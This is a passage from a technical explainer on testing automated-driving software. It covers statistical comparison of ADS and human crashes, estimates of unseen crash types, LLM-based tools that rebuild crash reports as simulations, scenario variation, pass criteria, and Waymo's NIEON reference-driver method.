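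- Have a person code a random sample and compare it with the model's output field by field, counting invented details separately from missed ones.

The first check is not enough by itself, because the copied words may appear in the record without supporting the answer. For example, "The vehicle was stopped" could refer to either car. The sample coded by hand also needs to be fairly large. If 3 percent of the model's outputs contained an invented detail, a person checking 100 of them would find no invented details about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

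### Comparing automated and human crashes

To distinguish a weakness of automated vehicles from something that happens to everyone in city traffic, an analyst needs human crashes from similar conditions. None of the methods above can make this distinction. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 California crashes of vehicles with an ADS to five crashes of human-driven vehicles. They looked for human crashes at the same place or, where there were too few, at a similar place within 5 miles. They also controlled for road type, day of the week and time of day. They then fitted a statistical model that compares each ADS crash only with its own five matches.

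The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 for turning means that the odds that a crash involved turning were twice as high for the ADS vehicles as for the human drivers.

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
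| Side-on (broadside) collision | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.33 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that an ADS is safer than a human driver in most situations but worse at dawn, at dusk and when turning. Their method cannot establish either point, because it compares crashes with other crashes and uses no mileage data. For example, if human drivers have 100 crashes over a given number of miles and an ADS has 40 over the same miles, with five at dusk in each case, the odds that a crash happened at dusk are 5 to 95 for the humans and 5 to 35 for the ADS. The odds ratio is 2.7 even though both had the same number of dusk crashes, because the ADS had far fewer crashes at other times.

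The dawn and dusk result has further problems. The full data show the opposite pattern, with dawn and dusk accounting for 3.5 percent of crashes involving automation and 4.9 percent of human crashes. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the full data include Level 2 cars. But if the 3.5 percent also applied to the matched sample, the estimate would be based on about 19 ADS crashes. Matching by time of day also removes most of the differences in light within each set of six crashes, leaving mainly differences in season and in how people judged when dusk had ended. A developer should read the few dawn and dusk ADS reports individually before paying for a programme of low-sun tests.

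The result for turning has a narrower interval and is easier to act on. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, as one explanation, that automated vehicles are slow to start a turn, which can lead to rear-end or sideswipe collisions with other traffic. If so, the test should measure how long the car takes to start turning as well as the path it follows.

Counting crashes per mile would answer the question that odds ratios cannot. Chen and Shladover did this for San Francisco, excluding freeways, and compared automated cars with Uber's human drivers. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as the Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often and Cruise's more often. But Chen and Shladover said their samples were still too small to support conclusions about safety, and dividing them by type of crash would make them even smaller.

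### Deciding which results deserve a test

A common crash type, an over-represented one and a single odd event call for different treatment.

The rear-end collision is the clearest case of a **common type**. It made up 62 percent of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied, yet its odds ratio in the matched comparison was below 1, because human drivers also have many rear-end crashes in the places where automated cars drive. In most of these collisions, the human-driven vehicle runs into the automated one. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted 252 crashes of this kind and 67 in which a vehicle equipped with an ADS hit a human-driven one. A person was driving the ADS vehicle in 72 percent of the 67, which leaves about 19 in which the automation was driving.

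A developer needs some tests of the common type, but hundreds of near-identical ones would add little. It is more useful to ask whether the automated car gave the driver behind a reason to misjudge it. The 13 "Hesitation" crashes suggest a scenario in which the car waits at a junction, starts to move and stops again. The driver behind may see it start, look away to check for cross traffic, and follow. The tester would vary the gap in the cross traffic and count how often the car starts without completing the manoeuvre.

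If a crash type is **over-represented**, such as turning, the analyst should check why before the developer builds a large set of tests. Robotaxis may simply turn more often than the human drivers in the comparison. The analyst should read the reports of the crashes behind the ratio and, if the company will share the figures, divide the number of turning crashes by the number of turns. If the excess remains, the developer has found a weakness that affects many trips, and a full logical scenario is worth building.

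A single odd event can justify a test immediately if it could cause serious harm and has a plausible mechanism that could operate again. The dragging in San Francisco happened once, so it would have been at the bottom of a list ordered by frequency. The crash in which the automated car stopped, merged left and hit another road user also deserves a test, because the car may have pulled out into a vehicle it should have detected. But if a wiring fault in one prototype caused an event, inspecting the other cars would be more useful than writing a driving scenario.

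### Estimating what nobody has reported yet

Even a perfect search finds only what is in the records. Suppose that a certain type makes up 1 percent of all crashes and that an analyst has 200 independent reports. Each report has a 99 percent chance of being some other type, so the chance that none of them shows this one is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13 percent.

An analyst would need to read about 300 randomly chosen reports to have only a 5 percent chance of missing a crash type that makes up 1 percent of crashes. For a type that makes up 0.1 percent of crashes, the chance of missing it in 200 reports is 82 percent.

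This calculation requires a guess at how common the missing type is. The Good-Turing estimate avoids the guess by using the types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next report is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen once ÷ number of reports

This works because removing a report from the set eliminates its type only if no other report is of that type. The share of reports that are the only one of their type therefore indicates how often a new report will be of a type not yet in the set. The figures below are invented.

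| Type of crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind after it stops | 22 |
| Another vehicle changes lane into the car | 11 |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind as it slows | 8 |
| Another vehicle runs a red light and hits the car | 3 |
| The car hits the opening door of a parked vehicle | 2 |
| The car hits a ladder that has fallen off a lorry | 1 |
| The car hits a chain across the entrance to a car park | 1 |
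| A vehicle reverses out of a driveway into the car | 1 |
| A barrier comes down on the car's roof | 1 |
| **Total** | **50** |

Four types appear once, so an estimated 4/50, or 8 percent, of future reports will be of a type not on the list. The estimate gives no information about what those types are, how many there are or how dangerous they might be. It is also rough, since one more type with a single report would raise it to 10 percent.

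The estimate depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides crashes into types. Song and colleagues' 168 crashes contain 55 sequences that occur only once, which gives an estimated 33 percent chance that the next crash will have a new exact sequence. If the analyst uses their seven groups instead, the estimate is zero because no group has only one member. That zero is an artefact, since the algorithm has to put every crash into a group, however unusual. The analyst should therefore fix the definitions before counting, and define a new type as one that would need a different test.

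Both calculations also assume that the reports are independent and that future crashes will come from the same mix. Ten cars with the same software fault may produce ten similar reports in a month. If 200 reports contained only as much information as 100 independent ones, the chance of missing the 1 percent type would rise from 13 to 37 percent. NHTSA warns against assuming that its incident data are statistically representative. A new city or software version can also change the mix, so the analyst should recalculate the estimate for each, using only the reports that apply to it.

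## Turning a crash report into a simulation

To simulate a reported crash, someone has to turn the report's text, and usually a sketch, into a road, a starting position and speed for every vehicle, and instructions for how each one moves. Ordinary crash reports leave out most of the numbers this requires. *TRACE* (2026) describes a tool for rebuilding crashes in the open-source simulator CARLA, and calls the lack of precise data on the vehicles' movements before impact a critical challenge.

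An engineer should build two simulations of each crash. In the first, every vehicle follows a script and the crash happens as reported. In the second, the software under test drives one of the vehicles and can avoid the crash. Without the first simulation, a run of the second with no collision is hard to interpret, because the software may have driven well or the engineer may have reconstructed the crash badly.

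### From words and a sketch to a running crash

The first step is to extract facts from the report's text. In *SoVAR*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to extract ten: the weather, light, type of road, number of lanes, speed limit, number of road users and type of collision, and each road user's lane, direction and actions. They instructed the model to leave out any manoeuvre that a driver intended but never began. For example, a driver who was about to turn right when another car hit him was still going straight, so simulating the turn would put the impact in the wrong place.

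A sketch can supply positions that the text lacks, but language models that handle images are poor at counting lanes and locating vehicles in a drawing. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore cuts each sketch into pieces, such as a single strip of road or one vehicle's movement between two points. The model answers a question about each piece, and the program combines the answers. If they conflict, the answer about the roads overrides the one about the lanes, which overrides the one about the vehicles.

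Next, the engineer needs a road for the simulation. SoVAR searches an existing simulator map for roads of the right type with enough lanes, while CrashAgent builds a new road from the description. Using an existing map is quicker, but a description such as "straight road, three lanes" doesn't specify slopes or sight lines. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, a curve and a crest limited the view of the stopped car, so a flat road with the right number of lanes would not reproduce those conditions.

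The vehicles then need paths that bring them to the same place at the same time. Suppose one car turns left across the path of another. SoVAR finds the area where their possible paths overlap and sets conditions for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them at once. Each car must start in its reported lane, travel in the lane's direction and end in the overlap. Their travel times must also match:

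distance₁ / speed₁ = distance₂ / speed₂

If the turning car starts 30 metres from the overlap at 5 metres per second, it arrives after 6 seconds. To arrive at the same time, an oncoming car must start 90 metres away at 15 metres per second, or 60 metres away at 10 metres per second. A report that gives no speeds fits both versions. CrashAgent searches by trial and error instead. It selects the values that bring the colliding vehicles close together, keep everyone else apart and preserve the order of the impacts.

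A scenario language stores the result in a form that simulators can read. OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the engineering association ASAM, describes what moves, and its companion OpenDRIVE describes the road. An OpenSCENARIO file lists the vehicles and a "storyboard" of actions, each with a condition that starts it, such as "change lane when 60 metres from the stopped car". Scenic, a programming language, suits logical scenarios particularly well because a value can be a range or a probability distribution. If a Scenic program gives a car's speed as 8 to 12 metres per second, the simulator can draw a new speed for each run.

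Finally, the engineer runs the script and compares the crash with the report. TRACE accepts a reconstruction if it meets three conditions:

- The crash happens within 5 metres of the reported location.
- Each vehicle's point of impact is within two positions of the reported one on a clock face, where 12 is the front and 6 the rear.
- Each vehicle turns left, turns right or goes straight, as reported.

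These conditions suit brief reports, but they are loose. None of them concerns speed, so a simulated crash at 20 mph could pass as a reconstruction of one at 70 mph. The tolerance of two clock positions either way also covers an arc of 120 degrees, which could hide the difference between a frontal and a side impact, the two types that Cruise's software confused. An NTSB report often gives a recorded speed and a measured location, which allow a much stricter comparison.

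### From hand-written rules to language models

People reconstructed crashes from written accounts before language models could help. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a project by Queiroz and colleagues that recreated 18 usable concrete scenarios from such accounts.

Gambi, Huynh and Fraser published AC3R, an early attempt to automate the work, in 2019. It used conventional language processing to identify the road users and their actions, then generated a script to move the simulated vehicles. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), it could handle only simple crashes, such as rear-end collisions. *TARGET* (2023) adds that AC3R needed well-formatted police reports and that conventional language processing often picks out keywords in a text without capturing its meaning.

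Guo and colleagues compared AC3R with SoVAR on 150 reports from NMVCCS, NHTSA's older survey of crashes between human drivers. AC3R identified the type of collision correctly in 12 percent of reports and SoVAR in 91 percent. For the drivers' actions, the figures were 44 and 76 percent. GPT-4 without SoVAR's detailed instructions scored 55 percent on actions, so the instructions accounted for much of the improvement. AC3R's paths also followed fixed patterns, so a car on a wider road could turn into the oncoming lane. None of AC3R's scenarios worked on the new roads in the comparison.

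Research has grown quickly since then. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies and identified 27 limitations. Three newer tools show how the approach has developed:

- Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Txt2Sce*, converted California collision reports into OpenSCENARIO files.
- Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, read both the text and the sketches in NHTSA's CIREN cases. Their language model fills in a fixed form, and a template turns the form into a Scenic program.
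- Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, had a language model write Scenic code one component at a time, with similar code as examples. Their 123 descriptions came from NHTSA crash and pre-crash data, United Nations regulations and a public driving benchmark.

| Tool | Material | Facts extracted correctly | Scenarios that worked | Driving software tested | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
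| SoVAR, Guo and colleagues | 150 reports for extraction, 150 for reconstruction, 200 for testing | 76 to 100%, depending on the fact | 83% reproduced the collision | Apollo 6.0 (open-source) | 25 collisions |
| CrashAgent, Li and colleagues | 100 CISS reports for roads, 50 for movements | Number of lanes: 50% | 92% contained a collision | None | – |
| Txt2Sce, Ji and colleagues | 387 reports, reduced to 33 scenarios | 88 to 98% | All 33 ran after corrections by hand; 31 matched the report | Autoware (open-source) | 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including 179 collisions |
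| Extended Scenic, Safa and colleagues | 100 CIREN cases, 50 of them checked for accuracy | 97 to 100% | Not reported | Autoware (open-source) | Traffic-rule violations, no total given |
| Chat2Scenic, Gao and colleagues | 123 descriptions | – | 76% ran | None | – |

None of these projects tested the software that robotaxi companies or carmakers deploy. Guo and colleagues describe Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, as industrial-grade, but they tested its open-source release. Autoware is an open-source system that researchers often use. The results show that rebuilt crashes can expose faults in driving software, but not how a commercial fleet would perform.

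The percentages in the table also measure different things. Each of SoVAR's extraction figures covers a single fact, but a scenario needs all ten. If errors were independent, only about 32 percent of reports would be fully correct. Errors probably cluster in the difficult reports, so the true share may be higher, but it cannot exceed the 76 percent for drivers' actions. The 83 percent for reconstruction is based on correctly extracted movements, so extraction errors would reduce it further.

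CrashAgent's 92 percent is even easier to misread, because the component that searches for suitable values looks specifically for ones that make the vehicles collide. Without it, only 8 percent of the scenarios contained a collision. The simulated crash also doesn't always match the one in the report. The number of lanes was right for only half of the roads tested, and the vehicles' relative starting positions were right in little more than 60 percent of scenarios.

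Chat2Scenic also reports programs that ran but were inaccurate. Among the programs that ran, weather and time of day scored 96 percent for accuracy, but moving and stationary objects, including the vehicles that crash, scored only 58 percent.

The collisions also need to be sorted by who was at fault. SoVAR's tests led to 25 collisions, compared with four when the other vehicles followed random paths, which suggests that crash reports are a good source of difficult situations. In some of the 25, Apollo turned without giving way or failed to slow for a vehicle pulling out. In others, the other vehicle broke the rules, for example by driving on the wrong side of the road, and Guo and colleagues did not blame Apollo.

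Ji and colleagues counted 1,788 behaviours, of which 1,143 concerned smoothness, such as jerky acceleration. They traced one group of failures to Autoware's control modules, which started before receiving a destination. This is a real software fault, but it has little to do with the crashes in the reports.

### Rebuilding the San Antonio crash

The San Antonio crash, in which a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stopped Honda, looks easy to rebuild because the road was straight and neither car turned. A functional scenario for it might read: "At night, a car under Level 2 control travels in the centre lane of a straight, lit highway. Another car is stopped in that lane. A third vehicle, far ahead of the first, changes lanes to pass the stopped car. The driver of the first car is not watching the road."

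The next table adds a range and one concrete value for each parameter. "NTSB" marks values from the investigation, and "assumed" marks values chosen for this example. The ranges are also assumed unless the table gives a source.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario | Basis for the concrete value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test car's speed | 55 to 80 mph | 74.7 mph throughout | NTSB for the speed at impact; assumed for the rest of the approach |
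| Distance at which the stopped car comes into view | 100 to 400 metres | 400 metres | NTSB |
| Stopped car's lane | Same lane as the test car | Centre lane | NTSB |
| Stopped car's position within the lane | Up to 1 metre left or right of the middle | In the middle, facing forwards | Assumed |
| Stopped car's rear lights | On or off | Off | Assumed |
| Time from the lead vehicle's lane change to the impact | 5 to 15 seconds (witness's estimates) | 10 seconds | Assumed, within the witness's range |
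| Lead vehicle's distance from the stopped car when it changes lane | 30 to 100 metres | 60 metres | Assumed |
| Lead vehicle's speed | 60 to 75 mph | 70 mph | Assumed |
| Lighting | Daylight, dark with street lights, dark without | Dark with street lights | NTSB |
| Driver's response | None, or braking after an alert | None | NTSB |

The speed range starts low enough for Ford's cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles and ends at 80 mph, the highest speed at which BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving.

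The engineer sets up the concrete scenario by working backwards from the impact. The Ford travels at 33.4 metres per second, so a run that starts 500 metres from the Honda lasts 15 seconds. Five seconds in, the Ford is 334 metres from the Honda, and the lead vehicle changes lane 60 metres from the Honda. The lead vehicle must therefore have started the run about 284 metres ahead of the Ford. In the scripted version, the Ford should then hit the back of the Honda at 74.7 mph without braking or steering.

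The lead vehicle could make the crash unavoidable only by changing lanes much later than the witness described. If the Ford takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 96 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.9 seconds at its original speed. Even at the low end of the witness's range, a lane change 5 seconds before impact would have left the Ford 167 metres in which to brake. A much later lane change belongs in the separate cut-out scenario.

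An engineer short of time might use a ready-made scenario instead. Chat2Scenic's collection includes a description from United Nations Regulation 171 of a cut-out, in which a lead car swerves suddenly to avoid a stationary motorcycle or truck. It fits the Philadelphia crash better than the San Antonio crash, which was not a cut-out.

Several of the published tools would have lost the details that make the San Antonio crash worth testing. Ji and colleagues removed rear-end collisions by keyword before giving their reports to the language model, so they would have discarded a similar report. Guo and colleagues' published rules for SoVAR keep each vehicle at a constant speed no higher than the speed limit, which was 70 mph in San Antonio. Safa and colleagues' form has no field for speed. If a report gives no speed, their program uses 10 metres per second, or 22 mph, far below the speed at which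 Ford's cruise control did not respond to stopped cars. The resulting scenario would run without errors and could match the sketch, but it would not test this weakness.

### How a rebuilt crash can mislead

**Invented details** can come from the conversion program as well as the language model. Even when the model correctly outputs "not mentioned", the program may replace that with a default. Safa and colleagues' program replaces a missing direction with "opposite direction", which they call the highest-risk configuration. If a report omits which way a stopped car faced, this default could turn a rear-end crash into a head-on one.

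Guo and colleagues justify SoVAR's defaults by arguing that details missing from a report were not crucial to the crash. The San Antonio crash is a counterexample, because the missing record from the forward sensors would show whether the Ford had detected the Honda. Ji and colleagues are more careful about some omissions. Their program does not build a scenario if the report lacks the vehicles' actions or relative positions, but it fills in missing speeds, using 6 metres per second for a car.

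To check for invented details, the engineer labels every value as measured, claimed by a witness, inferred or assumed, as in the San Antonio table. The engineer then reruns the test with each assumed value at both ends of its plausible range. If turning on the Honda's rear lights changes the result, someone needs to find out whether they were on at the time of the crash.

A program can catch some errors by comparing the extracted facts with each other. In one of CrashAgent's examples, the model describes a vehicle as coming "from the south", although in the report it was travelling south. Checking that a southbound vehicle starts north of the point of impact can catch this error.

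**Physically impossible paths** are a risk whenever a script moves a vehicle through a list of positions. The sideways acceleration in a turn is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius. A car taking a turn with a 10-metre radius at 30 mph would need 18 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. The simulator may still show the car making the turn. SoVAR's measure of success would not catch this, because it checks only whether a vehicle crosses a line illegally and whether the collision angle matches the report.

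The engineer should calculate the acceleration along every path and reject values that a real vehicle could not reach. They can also check a path by having a simulated car with realistic tyres and steering follow it. If the car drifts wide, either the path is wrong or the real driver lost control, in which case the script has to include the skid.

**Missing sensor effects** are harder to notice because the simulation may look perfect. SoVAR bypassed Apollo's perception software and sent Apollo the exact position of every object, partly because the simulator could not reproduce lidar data in bad weather. This is a reasonable way to test planning and braking, but it cannot show whether the car would have detected the hazard. A San Antonio test run this way would give the software the Honda's position from the start.

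The best way to check the simulation is to run the software version that crashed. If it avoids the collision, the simulation probably lacks something that contributed to the real one. A repeat of the crash is not enough to validate the simulation. BlueCruise's cruise control would not respond to the Honda at 74.7 mph however good the simulated sensors were, because Ford designed it that way. Automatic emergency braking does depend on sensor confidence, so the engineer should also compare the simulated sensors' output with a recording from a real car.

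There is such a recording of the Philadelphia crash, but not of the San Antonio one. In Philadelphia, the Ford first registered the stopped car 15 metres away, with a confidence of zero. If the simulated sensors report a similar car at 150 metres with full confidence, they are no use for testing emergency braking in the dark. The engineer could delay detection in the simulation to find the latest point at which the car can still stop, then measure on a test track when real sensors detect a stopped car at night.

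Using recorded sensor data, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, avoids the need to simulate the sensors. But the recording shows only what was visible from the original car's path, so it no longer matches the simulated car's position once the new software brakes or steers differently.

**A missed conflict** happens when the new software drives differently from the start and never meets the hazard. Suppose a simulated car is 100 metres from a junction, where another car will cross at 30 mph. In the original crash, the first car was also doing 30 mph and arrived after 7.5 seconds. If the new software drives at 25 mph, it arrives 1.5 seconds later, when the other car is already 20 metres past the meeting point. The run ends without a collision, but the software has not had to respond to the other car.

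A conflict with a stopped car does not depend on timing in this way, but a San Antonio run can still miss the conflict if the software moves to the right-hand lane early for an unrelated reason. SoVAR lets Apollo choose its own path from the starting point, and Guo and colleagues did not count the runs in which Apollo never encountered the other vehicle. Their 25 collisions from 200 reports therefore do not show that Apollo handled the other situations well.

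The engineer should record how close the vehicles came in time and space, and whether the software responded to the hazard. Runs in which the vehicles never came into conflict belong in a separate category, as neither passes nor failures. If the new software recognised the hazard early, as Uber reported for its rerun of the Tempe crash, the run is a success but does not test the emergency response.

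The engineer can make the vehicles meet again by starting the other car when the test car is a set number of seconds from the junction, instead of at a fixed time. Any changes to the other car's speed to keep it on a collision course should stop a few seconds before the cars would meet. Otherwise the test car cannot avoid the crash by slowing down, and the scenario no longer represents a driver who simply failed to give way.

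## Varying the scenario and deciding what counts as a pass

When new software avoids a rebuilt crash, the developer learns how it handles one combination of speeds, distances and reactions. The next crash of the same kind will have a different combination. Adjusting the software until it avoids the rebuilt crash may improve its performance only in that run. The tester therefore returns to the logical scenario and runs many concrete scenarios drawn from its ranges.

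In a cut-out, for example, the result depends on the test car's speed and on how far away the stopped vehicle is when the lead car reveals it. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), with the same half-second delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared as in the parked-van example. The table shows how fast the test car would hit the stopped vehicle if it stayed in its lane. The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at 74.7 mph.

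| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Revealed at 40 m | Revealed at 60 m | Revealed at 80 m | Revealed at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 39 m | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 55 mph | 55 m | Hits at 33 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 65 mph | 75 m | Hits at 49 mph | Hits at 32 mph | Stops | Stops |
| 74.7 mph | 96 m | Hits at 63 mph | Hits at 50 mph | Hits at 34 mph | Stops |
| 80 mph | 109 m | Hits at 70 mph | Hits at 59 mph | Hits at 45 mph | Hits at 25 mph |

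A replay tests one combination of speed and distance. If the replay had the car at 74.7 mph and the obstacle at 100 metres, the software would pass with less than 4 metres to spare. The developer would not learn that the car hits the obstacle at 34 mph when the lead car moves aside 20 metres later.

### Grids, random draws and boundary searches

The table is a small **grid** of five speeds and four distances. A grid is easy to read, and a tester can rerun it unchanged on every version of the software. But it grows quickly as parameters are added, and it leaves gaps, such as the 20 metres between the failing and passing distances at 74.7 mph.

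In **random sampling**, a program draws a value for each parameter from its range. If it draws values with realistic probabilities, the share of runs that fail estimates how often the car would fail when it meets this situation on the road. The method is inefficient for finding rare failures because most draws produce ordinary conditions. If one draw in 1,000 leads to a collision, there is still a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 3,000 draws.

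A **boundary search** concentrates test runs near the point where the result changes. At 74.7 mph, the tester starts with a distance at which the car hits the obstacle and one at which it stops, say 40 and 120 metres, and then repeatedly tests the midpoint. The car hits at 80 metres, stops at 100, hits at 90, hits at 95 and stops at 97.5. These five runs locate the boundary to within 2.5 metres, while a grid with 2.5-metre spacing would need 33 runs. The boundary also helps compare software versions. If it moves from 96 to 105 metres, the new version is worse, even though both versions pass at 110.

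This search assumes that more distance always helps, which may not be true of real software. At Tempe, the result could have been better or worse if Uber's system had reclassified the pedestrian at slightly different times. A few random runs on the supposedly safe side of the boundary would check the assumption. Runs very close to the boundary need repeating because a simulator can give different results for the same scenario.

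Search also makes it impossible to compare releases if the software's own failures determine the next scenarios, because each release then faces a different set. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo's main account of its scenario tests. They use a fixed library for comparisons and other methods to look for unknown failures. A smaller developer could do both by running a new search on each release and adding what it finds to a fixed set of regression tests.

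No method can vary everything. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of objects could make their library hundreds to thousands of times larger, so they vary only what could plausibly change the outcome. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway in front of a test car in the nearest lane, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. But they would need to vary parked vehicles that hide the driveway and traffic in the next lane that could prevent the test car from swerving.

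Some variations also change what other people would do. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) studied what would have happened if Waymo's test drivers had not taken over. They used counterfactual simulation, which reruns a recorded event with one thing changed. They first simulated the path the software would have taken and checked whether it overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap did not always mean a collision, because the other person might have reacted to the change. For example, if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the test driver kept going, the driver behind would have had a reason to brake that was absent from the recording. In such cases they replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would respond.

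"Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data" reports 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles of supervised driving in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. The simulated count depends on the model, which gave every road user a single fixed response. If a driver behind had reacted slightly later, a near miss might have become a collision, so a tester should vary the response time of the other drivers as well.

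### What counts as a pass

Testers then have to decide whether each run counts as a pass. In one cell of the table, the car is travelling at 74.7 mph when the obstacle appears 80 metres ahead, and it hits the obstacle at 34 mph.

If a pass means no collision, the car fails even though no car with these brakes and this delay could have stopped in time. That rule makes more sense where there is plenty of room, as in San Antonio.

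A standard based on injury would probably pass it, since research cited in the NTSB's BlueCruise report found that serious injuries are rare in rear-end crashes at such speeds. Waymo counts a simulated collision between vehicles as a serious injury event if somebody has at least a 5 percent chance of a serious injury. The threshold is 10 percent for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians, and 1.5 percent for children, because the injury data Waymo used did not account for a pedestrian's age. Software does better under this standard if it brakes hard when a crash is unavoidable, which Uber's did not do at Tempe. On its own, though, the standard would leave a large number of minor collisions uncounted.

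ISO 34502, an international standard on scenario-based testing, describes two further options. One is a rate limit, for example that hazardous behaviour must occur less than once in a given number of hours. This rate has to be measured mainly through driving. A single run cannot show whether a vehicle meets the limit, and a library of scenarios can do so only if each scenario is weighted by how often it happens on the road. Waymo's scenarios have no such weights.

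In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, although inconsistent judgements about which crashes police would attend may explain some of the gap. A system can therefore do much worse in a particular place or situation than it does on average. The figures also exclude behaviour that did not end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

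The other option in ISO 34502 is a reference driver model, which represents how a competent and careful person would respond. The automated car must prevent any crash that this driver would prevent. The result depends largely on the response time chosen for the reference driver. In the cut-out, a reference driver who takes one second to start braking would hit the obstacle at 48 mph, so the car that hits it at 34 mph passes. If the reference driver took only 0.3 seconds, the impact would be at 26 mph and the same car would fail.

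### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a driver who is sober, rested and already looking at the hazard. Kusano and colleagues say nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone occasionally looks away from the road.

The model calculates a response time from how quickly the surprising event develops:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

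The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until it has fully developed. Waymo fitted the line to recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. In an invented example with an intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.5, a driver would respond after 0.7 seconds to a car that swerves across in 0.4 seconds, and after 1.5 seconds to one that drifts across in 2 seconds.

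Waymo makes the standard stricter or more lenient by changing the intercept, which roughly amounts to choosing a driver from the population who reacts faster or slower. For conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, it uses a smaller intercept than for conflicts with vehicles, so its software has to beat a driver who reacts faster. Waymo simulates the driver braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result. This gives the simulated driver an advantage over a real one, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

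### Thirteen thousand scenarios

Waymo compares its software with NIEON across a library of scenarios. The 2022 account by Kusano and colleagues covers the launch of driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, on roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. The evaluation included more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of which involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

Waymo started with a systematic list of combinations, such as a cyclist crossing from the right while the car turns left, and deleted those that could not lead to a conflict or lay outside the ODD. It checked the list against national crash databases and video of human crashes and near misses. Engineers who knew the system added conditions likely to cause it problems, such as a low sun or a steep hill. Waymo also used its own driving data to see how the new cities differed. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians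 in 10 seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so the team staged tests in which people broke out of a crowd into the road and somebody jumped from the back of a double-parked lorry.

Most scenarios used sensor recordings from a test track. Engineers could later make a scenario more dangerous by changing the other vehicle's speed or position. To check the simulator, Waymo ran about 70 scenarios on the track with soft dummies and the same software. It required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track did.

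The team sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. This prevents good results with crossing cars from making up for poor ones with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the standard, but they do not publish the number of collisions in each group.

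A group of scenarios is useful only if a better driver would do better in it. Waymo checks this by slowing down NIEON's responses and counting how many more collisions result. Suppose that in 100 scenarios the normal model has 20 collisions and a slower one has 22. The test statistic is

*z* = (0.22 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.5

which is well below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the difference could easily be chance. Waymo would add scenarios to that group until it could tell the two apart.

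For the same reason, the library does not concentrate on situations that NIEON handles easily or cannot escape. Kusano and colleagues argue that adding more of them would not affect the comparison, because the software and NIEON would have the same outcome. That is reasonable for unavoidable crashes, but it is true of easy situations only if the software succeeds wherever an attentive person would, which it did not at Tempe or in San Antonio. Waymo uses other methods to find such failures, including hazard analysis and simulated drives through recorded traffic. A developer who copied only the comparison with a reference driver would have few tests for the kind of failure that killed people in those two crashes.

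The method also covers only conflicts that somebody else starts. It does not test whether the car pulls out in front of someone, or estimate whether the car's braking would cause another vehicle to hit it from behind, a common type of crash in the California reports.

### How much the library missed

Waymo also measured the library's coverage against its own road tests. Its staff reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and simulation showed that the car would otherwise have hit something in a conflict started by another road user. The library had no counterpart for 106 of these cases (25 percent), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unexpected ways.

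This is better evidence than the size of the library because it compares the scenarios with events the team had not used to write them. It is also more direct than estimating unseen types from those that appear only once. If the 419 events were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. But the figure depends on the reviewers' judgement of how similar an event must be to a scenario to count as covered.

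The result suggests that gaps come in clusters. If the team had already covered those departures from parking spots and driveways, only 60 of the 419 events, or 14 percent, would have been missing. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, so repeating the check on the same 419 would not show whether coverage has improved more generally. For that, it would need a fresh set of events, preferably from a new city.

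### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

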